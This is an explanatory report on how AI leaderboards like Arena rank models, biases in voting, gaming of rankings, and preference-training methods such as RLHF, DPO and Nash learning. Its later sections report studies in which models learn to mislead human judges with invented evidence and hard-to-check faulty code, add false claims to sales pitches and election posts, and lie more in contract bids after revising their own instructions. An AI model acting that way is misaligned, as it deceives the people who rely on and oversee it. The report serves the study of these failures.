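MT-bench was by far the steadiest of the AI contests. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, which its designers wrote to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Huang and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the careful questions and the expert judges. The questions, or the models that answered them, probably matter more than the experts, because MT-bench stayed much steadier than the public arenas even when a model judged the answers. It also compared only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps than a crowded leaderboard, where two models are likely to be almost level at the top.

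Removing 17 of almost 110,000 NBA game results also changed the top-ranked team, even though nobody disputes who won those games. First place is fragile mainly because the leaders are so close. The test is also deliberately harsh, since it removes the votes that most affect the ranking. Losing two votes at random would almost never change who comes first.

Arena now has about 160 times as many votes as the set that Huang and colleagues studied, but the stability of a lead depends more on how many votes the top models have than on the total. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes in mid-November, and each win added roughly 0.08 points to its score, so removing about 50 of its wins would have erased its lead. The published margins already show that a lead like that is uncertain, but they sometimes understate how fragile a lead is. On some leaderboards, Huang and colleagues found that one model held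 first place alone even after allowing for the margins, but lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes.

One proposal is for arenas to ask voters how confident they are, filter out requests that reveal little about the models, and send specialised questions to people who can judge them. Poems and film recommendations are among the most common topics on Chatbot Arena, and two strong models' answers on these topics may differ only in matters of taste.

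### Contests over longer work

Visitors can compare two chat answers in about a minute. Judging a system that carries out a task on a computer takes longer, and the judge needs to see what it did. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a site for comparing such systems. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop and writes a task, such as sending a CV to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both, picks the better one or a tie, and marks whether each agent completed the task correctly.

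The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, which came from 1,058 users and covered 12 agents. To check the labels, they gave each of 100 recordings to three new judges. Agreement on which agent was better was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 1140, although users marked a slightly smaller share of Sonnet 4's attempts as correct (52.0% against 52.3%). Correctness influenced votes the most, but users also gave credit for how an agent worked, for instance when it noticed and fixed its own mistakes. The ranking also depended on the tasks, and several agents changed places when the researchers split 1,000 tasks into those that resembled OSWorld, an established automatic test, and those that didn't. Arena itself has ranked agents since June 2026, based partly on what happens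 during and after the work rather than on votes alone.

Some well-known evaluations use the same side-by-side format but replace one of the models with a person. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work that took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's results sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

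The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. This is a win rate against human work, so it needs no Bradley–Terry fit and is easier to interpret than a score of 1526. But one comparison took an expert over an hour, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. Even with that much care, two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

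The headline figure in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI with people. It is the share of real freelance projects on which evaluators judge an AI agent's result to be at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

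## What wins votes besides a better answer?

An Arena score predicts how often visitors will pick a model's answers, and it can rise without the answers improving. Voters may reward features, such as length, that make an answer look better than it is. Developers may also exploit how the site ranks models, for instance by testing many versions of a model and releasing whichever scored highest. Arena can measure the effect of a voting habit and subtract it from the scores, but it needs rules to restrain developers.

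### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, users of Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a study by the group that then ran the site, found part of the explanation in presentation. The group added four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, one each for the difference in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. Arena later handled position bias in the same way. The term for length starts from

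$$z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

where ℓ is an answer's length in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give *z* = 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

LMSYS rescaled four features of responses to make them comparable and obtained coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, a model whose responses are longer by that amount than an equally good opponent's wins about 56% of their battles. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. The same difference in lists equals about 5 points. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th place and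 Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

This correction, called style control, leaves out tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used a model to sort Arena answers into five tones. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun. But these raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, since a positive answer may also be longer or come from a better model. When the fit included length, formatting and each model's strength, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

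Style control corrects only for features that someone has measured. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists, so the coefficient included some of the effect of length. An unrecorded trait, such as sounding confident, could distort the scores in the same way. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also corrects for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in its search contests, so it ranked those models without style control while it studied the difference.

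As with the company bias, the correction can remove credit for real merit. A step-by-step explanation, for instance, makes an answer both longer and better. In a cleaner test, voters would see the same content at randomly chosen lengths. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such trials.

### Checking the facts

Style matters most when it hides mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Asking judges to assess accuracy and other qualities separately improved the verdicts of model judges but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. The workers may not have noticed the errors, in which case asking them to give accuracy more weight would hardly help.

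In July 2026, Arena began fact-checking answers itself. It drew a random sample of battles and extracted the claims in each answer, keeping only those that someone could check on the web. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." A system of AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it had already established, then averaged them for each answer.

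The difference between the two averages decides a second, factual contest:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/T}}$$

Here *p̄* is the average probability that an answer's claims are true, and *y* is A's share of the win, which is 0.5 when the averages are equal. Arena set *T* so that these results vary about as much as human votes. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when the claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. If neither answer makes checkable claims, the battle has no factual result.

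Arena then finds one set of scores, *R*, that fits both kinds of result, by minimising

$$L(R) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(R) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(R)$$

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. Each *L* measures how badly the scores predict one kind of result, and *w* is the weight on accuracy, 25% by default. The ordinary leaderboard has *w* = 0, and visitors must switch the factual version on.

If accuracy had a weight of 100%, a model could rank well by saying almost nothing and so avoiding errors. Under Arena's rule, an answer with ten claims that average 90% loses to an answer with one claim at 99%, though most readers would learn more from the first. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the checking as "very pedantic" and argues that people would prefer the short, flawless answer only when the stakes are extremely high. Arena's choice of 25% is a judgement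 call, and it expects that weight to keep inaccurate models away from the top while still letting human preference count for more.

The study covered more than 2 million claims. Over 1.3 million came from about 130,000 text battles, and the rest came from 40,000 battles between models with web search. In 76% of text battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim, and answers averaged five claims each. About 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have about an even chance of getting them all right.

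Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally gained or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, which it had since replaced.

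Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' popularity and their accuracy, but did not report how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers. The correlation provides little evidence about individual votes. A model that often refuses to answer would score well on accuracy and badly with voters, which alone would weaken the correlation. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells data for training models and so has an interest in faulting free votes. Careful judges also disagree with each other, as GDPval's experts often did, so the 52% is not an error rate.

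Fact-checking catches errors whatever style they are written in, but it covers only claims that can be checked on the web. If a model claims that all its tests passed when it ran none, a web search can't show that the claim is false. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, checks records of agents at work for false reports of this kind. Fact-checking also misses bad advice that consists entirely of true statements, and the harm from such advice may come much later.

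### Llama 4

Developers who know what voters like can train a model to provide it. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, reached second place on Arena. Users who tried it elsewhere were puzzled that it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality".

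In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was an experimental version of Maverick, customised to please voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version of Maverick as a separate entry and changed its rules. In an example from Surge AI, the experimental version was asked for the time and replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but no straight answer. It was one of the models that dropped when Chen, Chiang and colleagues corrected for style and tone the same month.

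The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. Meta's entry combined judge hacking with a mismatch between the tested and released models. A site can forbid the mismatch, but forbidding training on voters' tastes is much harder, since developers also train on those tastes when they improve a model in ways people value.

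### The best of ten equal entries

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the ranking also favoured companies that tested many versions. A developer could test versions privately, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers collected random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. This approximate method identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

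This helps even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten identical models, each with a true score of 1500, and collects enough votes for a margin of error of ±10. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 5.1 points. One entry has an even chance of scoring above 1500, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. On average, the highest of ten such scores lies 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

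$$1500 + 1.54 \times 5.1 \approx 1508$$

The developer publishes 1508 and appears to have gained 8 points, twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in mid-November 2026. The gain grows slowly with the number of entries:

| Identical entries | Expected excess in the best score |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

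Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The gap between the different versions is less likely to be due to chance alone, so choosing the better one probably also meant choosing a model that voters really preferred.

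The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena pointed out that these figures came from a simulation and depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is consistent with the table above. Arena's figure seems right if the advantage comes only from luck, but a company whose versions really differ can gain much more.

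New votes gradually remove the part of a model's score that is due to luck. If the published score combines the original votes with an equal number of new ones, an 8-point excess from luck shrinks to about 4 points, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. Arena's first answer, that it ranks only the final, public model, did not address the problem, because the developer may have chosen that model for its lucky score. However, new votes cannot correct for a version chosen because it suits voters' tastes, since new voters will like it too.

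### Who gets the practice material

A company with more models in more battles also sees more of the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%.

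Old requests are useful practice for new ones. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
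|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged these contests, and Arena replied that the result was therefore not evidence about human votes. That goes too far, because rankings from that set of requests had closely matched Arena's own. The gain may also have been real, since people do make these requests and a model that handles them better is more useful to them.

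Arena also disputed the data shares, putting open models at 40.9% of battles. Singh and colleagues' figures give a similar share, 38.6%, when the fully open-source models they counted separately (8.9%) are added to the open-weight models. Arena replied that it favoured the best models in its pairings whoever made them, and that large laboratories tested more versions because they developed more.

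Singh and colleagues also found that retiring a model can change how the remaining models rank. By their count, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though an official list named only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they gradually changed the kind of request halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the ranking of the other three, because the retired model's old results still counted but came mostly from the earlier kind of request.

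### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 promised a public list of retired models and the release of all votes behind the public ranking. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. In September, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" mark, which applies regardless of how many versions a company tested.

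By October 2026, Arena had also addressed the kind of mismatch seen in the Llama 4 case. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still test several versions privately and keep the losing scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and for publication of every score. Arena also still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, so those who test more get more data.

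### Replacing the voters with models

Model judges could avoid some of the voters' weaknesses, since they can check more claims and read long answers without getting tired. But they tend to favour their own answers, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiment that Huyen cites. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. If people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 battles, that model would choose them in 68 as the judge.

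Hiding the names does not stop a model judge from favouring its own answers, because models can partly recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 study, found this ability in GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the same study, training models to recognise their own text better or worse changed their preference for it in proportion.

Some of the preference may be deserved, since a strong model often writes the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that stronger judges mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But stronger judges were also more likely than weaker ones to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. Arena's 70% therefore isn't a pure measure of error, particularly as the human votes it uses for comparison are biased too.

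Arena's AutoEval, launched in July 2026, judges answers using a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes, rather than a general-purpose language model. To evaluate a new model, Arena has it answer real requests that other models have already answered. The reward model scores the new answer and the existing one, and Arena converts the difference into a probability that a visitor would prefer the new one. Arena combines these simulated votes with human votes on other models and can produce a score in under an hour. It labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

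The reward model predicted human votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On models released after its training data ended, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at above 0.98. It picked the stronger of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15.

These results show that AutoEval can predict the leaderboard, including any effect of length or charm on the votes, but it can't show that the voters were right. Arena also suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full test. That would save voters' time, but it would also make it easy for a developer to search hundreds of versions for the one that best suits voters' tastes.

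### What votes still measure well

Arena votes are still good evidence of which answer people prefer when they don't know which system wrote it. That preference is most of what matters when someone asks for a birthday message, a change of tone or an explanation pitched at the right level. Arena similarly defends style as part of communicating well. The person voting also wrote the request, so they know what they wanted better than an outside expert does.

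Another strength is that visitors keep submitting new requests. Some requests recur, but a developer cannot memorise the whole test in advance, as it could with a fixed set of published questions. Large leads are also hard to attribute to luck. Luck in choosing among 50 identical entries adds about 11 points, which could easily explain a lead of 4 points but not one of 100. Visitors can also judge many small programs by running them. They are less able to judge answers to legal questions, partly because they may not know the law, and Arena's fact-checkers found models least accurate on law and government.

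## How are models trained on human verdicts, and what do they learn?

Arena's AutoEval predicts which answer visitors would choose. Developers can use such predictions to train models as well as rank them, by adjusting a model until its answers are predicted to do well. RLHF for language models has the same three stages as Christiano and colleagues' experiments: people compare answers, software fits a reward model to the verdicts, and training raises the predicted reward. In the third stage, a penalty also keeps the language model close to its starting point.

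### Fitting the reward and limiting the drift

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the second stage as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{l})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

In this formula, *x* is a request, *y*ʷ the answer that won and *y*ˡ the one that lost. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and φ stands for the model's adjustable settings. The function σ turns the winner's lead in reward into a predicted chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips. If the two answers have equal rewards, the pair adds 0.69 to the sum. If the winner leads by two points, the pair adds 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the scores most in response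 to verdicts that contradict them, and some of those verdicts are the judge's mistakes.

In the third stage, the language model π changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the trained model's answers. The second measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model, π_ref. KL is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Without this penalty, training would move the model towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable and may be far too high.

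The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is weak (a small β), the trained model almost always gives the answer that a clear but modest majority of verdicts favour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, which means that about 73% of verdicts favour it. The trained model gives that answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

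The same equation allows a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the equation for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for both answers in a pair, which cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can then put the language model's probabilities into the loss and train the model directly on the verdicts, without a separate reward model. DPO still assumes that each answer has a single score.

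### When one score per answer misleads

That assumption can pick the wrong answer even when the verdicts contain no cycle. Imagine three answers to the same request, with every pair compared equally often:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

B has the best average, but A beats both B and C. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, as the average does. If C's reward is set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are 0.89 for A and 1.33 for B. These rewards predict that B beats A 61% of the time, although judges choose A over B 55% of the time. Training on them teaches the model to give B.

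B leads A only because of C, an answer that hardly anyone would choose over B. If C became rarer among the answers that people compare, B's lead would shrink, and once C made up less than one answer in nine, A would have the higher reward, even though neither A nor B had changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem: a reward model implicitly compares each answer with the others in its training data, so its scores depend on which system wrote that data.

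B is the better choice for someone who expects the alternative to be a random draw from the three, while A is better for someone who expects the strongest available rival. A developer whose model competes with other good models is probably closer to the second case.

### Training as a game between two models

Munos and colleagues proposed to drop the scores and treat training as a two-player game. Each player is a strategy for answering requests. Both answer the same request, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The objective is

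$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

π* is the strategy with the highest win rate against whichever opponent beats it most often. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum, and it is at a Nash equilibrium when both players use π*.

The equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. A player who knew the opponent's strategy could always win half the time by copying it, and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that the player can do as well without knowing it. In the example, the equilibrium is to answer A every time, because A wins 55% of the time against B or C and 50% against itself.

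This method needs no common scale of quality because the payoff depends on how two answers compare. It uses a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model reads both answers together and predicts what share of people would choose the first. Its predictions for A against B, B against C and A against C don't have to fit a single ranking. In principle, the answers can come from any system, but with limited data the predictions will be better for the kinds of answer that people often compared.

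The difference matters more when preferences are circular. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, here X, Y and Z, and three kinds of people, each of whom cares about only one comparison and is indifferent in the others. Suppose that 30% of people prefer Y to X, 35% prefer X to Z and 35% prefer Z to Y. If indifferent people choose at random, Y beats X in 65% of verdicts, X beats Z in 67.5%, and Z beats Y in 67.5%. The group therefore has no favourite, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

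X has the best average win rate, at 51.25%, so a model trained hard on a Bradley–Terry reward would always answer X. A rival could then beat it 65% of the time by always answering Y. The equilibrium is to answer X 35% of the time, Y 35% and Z 30%, which no rival can beat on average. It is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. If slightly more than a third of people belonged to the first group, the reward-trained model would switch from always answering X to always answering Y, while the equilibrium mixture would barely change.

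Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of human preferences. That seems right for the group, but each user still gets an answer picked at random, so some will get one they dislike. A model that could find out which kind of person it was talking to would serve users better than either method. Munos and colleagues also hope that working with preferences directly might avoid reward hacking. It can avoid errors that come from reducing verdicts to one score, but if people reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the equilibrium will still be the confident wrong answer.

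### Reaching the equilibrium

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play. The model answers each request several times, a preference model compares the answers, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its win rate against the others:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\,\eta\, P(y \,\succ\, \pi_t)}$$

The number η sets the step size. If the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often, B has the highest win rate, so its share grows fastest, while C's shrinks towards zero. When C falls below one answer in nine, A's win rate overtakes B's and the model starts shifting towards A. A reward model that developers refitted to fresh comparisons would switch to favouring A at the same point. In this example, the problem comes mostly from training against old comparisons, and new ones fix it, as they fixed the long rallies in Pong.

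When preferences form a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, collecting new comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because self-play can keep cycling through the three as it can in rock, paper, scissors. Zhou and colleagues note that the methods published in 2024 as self-play preference optimisation guarantee only that the average of all the versions of a model approaches the equilibrium, so the last version may still be cycling. The average is of little use for a large language model, since a developer would have to store and run every past version.

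Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, deals with this by changing the opponent. The model plays against a blend of its current self and the starting model, and they proved that the latest version then converges to the equilibrium of the game with a drift penalty. They tried it on summarising online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A model trained against a blend that gave the starting model one eighth of the weight beat an ordinary RLHF model 59.8% of the time. A model trained by pure self-play beat the RLHF model 48.9% of the time, and one trained against the starting model alone did so only 14.8% of the time. The RLHF model beat the starting model slightly more often than the Nash-MD model did (99.0% against 98.2%) but lost to the Nash-MD model directly, which resembles the example of B and A above on a smaller scale. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't tune the methods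 and that it is hard to compare a reward model and a preference model fairly.

Later work has mostly tried to reach the equilibrium faster or more reliably. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm takes a trial step against the present model, then takes the real step from the same starting point against the version that the trial produced. This lookahead reduces the circling. In theory, the remaining error shrinks by a constant fraction at each step instead of in proportion to 1/*T* after *T* steps. If that fraction were 10%, about 0.003% of the original error would remain after 100 steps, compared with 1% at the slower rate. In their language-model tests, the method won more comparisons than earlier ones did after the same amount of training.

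*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) showed that plain self-play also converges, but the proof requires a strong enough pull towards the starting model. The paper's Nash Prox method removes that condition by adding a second pull, towards a running average of the model's recent versions. The practical version performed about as well as competing methods. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to image generators, using people's choices between pairs of pictures, and reported better results than DPO-style methods on a range of measures.

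All of these algorithms maximise an average win rate, which can hide strong disagreement among judges. If half of the judges choose an answer 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, it scores 50%, the same as one that every judge chooses half the time. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average with risk measures from finance, which give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. Their models became safer, including on kinds of harm left out of training, with no significant loss in win rate. But a risk measure can only account for harms that someone recorded, so an answer that every judge likes at the time will score as safe even if it causes harm later.

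### Training on Arena's votes

In October 2026 Arena reported training two image generators on 5 million of its own votes. After training, FLUX.2-dev rose to second place on the public text-to-image leaderboard, and Ideogram 4 overtook every open-source model listed there. The reward came partly from the votes and partly from rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria for a good image.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports using a model as the judge for testing during development. In one comparison, the trained and untrained versions of an image generator each produced a picture for each of 1,000 Arena requests. The judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel any preference for one position. The leaderboard result is stronger evidence because it comes from visitors' blind votes.

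It shows that training a model on past votes helps it win new ones. It doesn't show whether the pictures are better in other ways, but the difference between winning votes and being better is probably small for pictures, since a visitor sees the whole result before voting. A misleading wiring diagram would be an exception. It is also awkward that Arena holds both the votes that are useful for training and the ranking on which the trained model competes. Singh and colleagues had already found that training on Arena's data helps most on the kind of request Arena receives.

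Models can also win more votes after training that doesn't use votes. In November 2026 Arena had AI agents click through applications that a model had built, and used only the results as the reward. The trained model gained 50 Arena points, enough to beat the original in about 57% of battles. Visitors evidently vote partly on whether the software works.

### Approval without correctness

The opposite case, in which people approve more while the work gets no better, is harder to spot because it can only be detected by checking against the ground truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks where the correctness of an output could be checked. A model either answered questions about a long passage or wrote programs to solve set problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers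 compared their decisions with the true answers for the model before and after RLHF.

RLHF made people more likely to approve the outputs but didn't make them correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading questions and 18.3 points for programs. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a rise of 24 points means people accept about 12 more wrong answers for every 100 answers it gives.

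The trained model had picked up particular ways of being wrong that nobody had asked for. On reading questions, it defended mistaken answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and its arguments were consistent but contained subtle errors of reasoning. Its faulty programs more often passed the tests that judges thought to write, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for, and were harder to read. A technique that detects models deliberately built to mislead did not work on these models, perhaps because they had learned to produce whatever judges accept rather than a distinct habit of lying that the technique could detect.

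This is judge hacking, though the result depends partly on the time limit. With a day for each program, the judges would surely have caught more of the bugs, and a model trained on those slower verdicts might have learned something different. But the judges had a few minutes, which is longer than the seconds most verdicts take. During training, automatic stand-ins for human judgment supplied the reward, and people only evaluated the results afterward.

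### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what models learn from the verdicts of an audience they are trying to persuade. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products from their Amazon descriptions, campaigning for real candidates from their biographies, and posting about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the message the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

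The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Afterwards GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged false claims. These are the results for text feedback on 1,024 new cases per task:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
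| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases. In a typical example, the untrained model didn't mention what a case for a sports watch was made of, but the trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing changed the stated death toll from at least 78 to 80.

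Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches amounts to roughly three more pitches in a thousand. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but won hardly more often, so the false claims can't have been a side effect of greater success. Llama's social media posts won more votes with fewer falsehoods. El and Zou also repeated all the experiments with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of life stories. Populist language in the campaign messages and misrepresentation in the sales pitches rose again, by 19% and 18% on average, but false claims in the elections task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

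The training did make the model's sales pitches more persuasive to real people. In 925 comparisons between pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, human participants said 520 times (56.2%) that the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The simulated audience had predicted 55.9%. Neither audience received the product. A customer who found that the case was made of a different material than the pitch had claimed would have changed the verdict, but the training would already have rewarded the claim by then.

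### Bidding for contracts

Unlike *Moloch's Bargain*, which trained its models, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) left them unchanged and let them rewrite their own instructions. In each of 50 invented business scenarios, two AI agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o also saw the profiles and counted false claims. After each session, the agent worked out why it had won or lost and revised its instructions for the next one.

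With no guidance about honesty, one round of revision raised the win rates of all six models, often from almost nothing:

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Turns with a false claim, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
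| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

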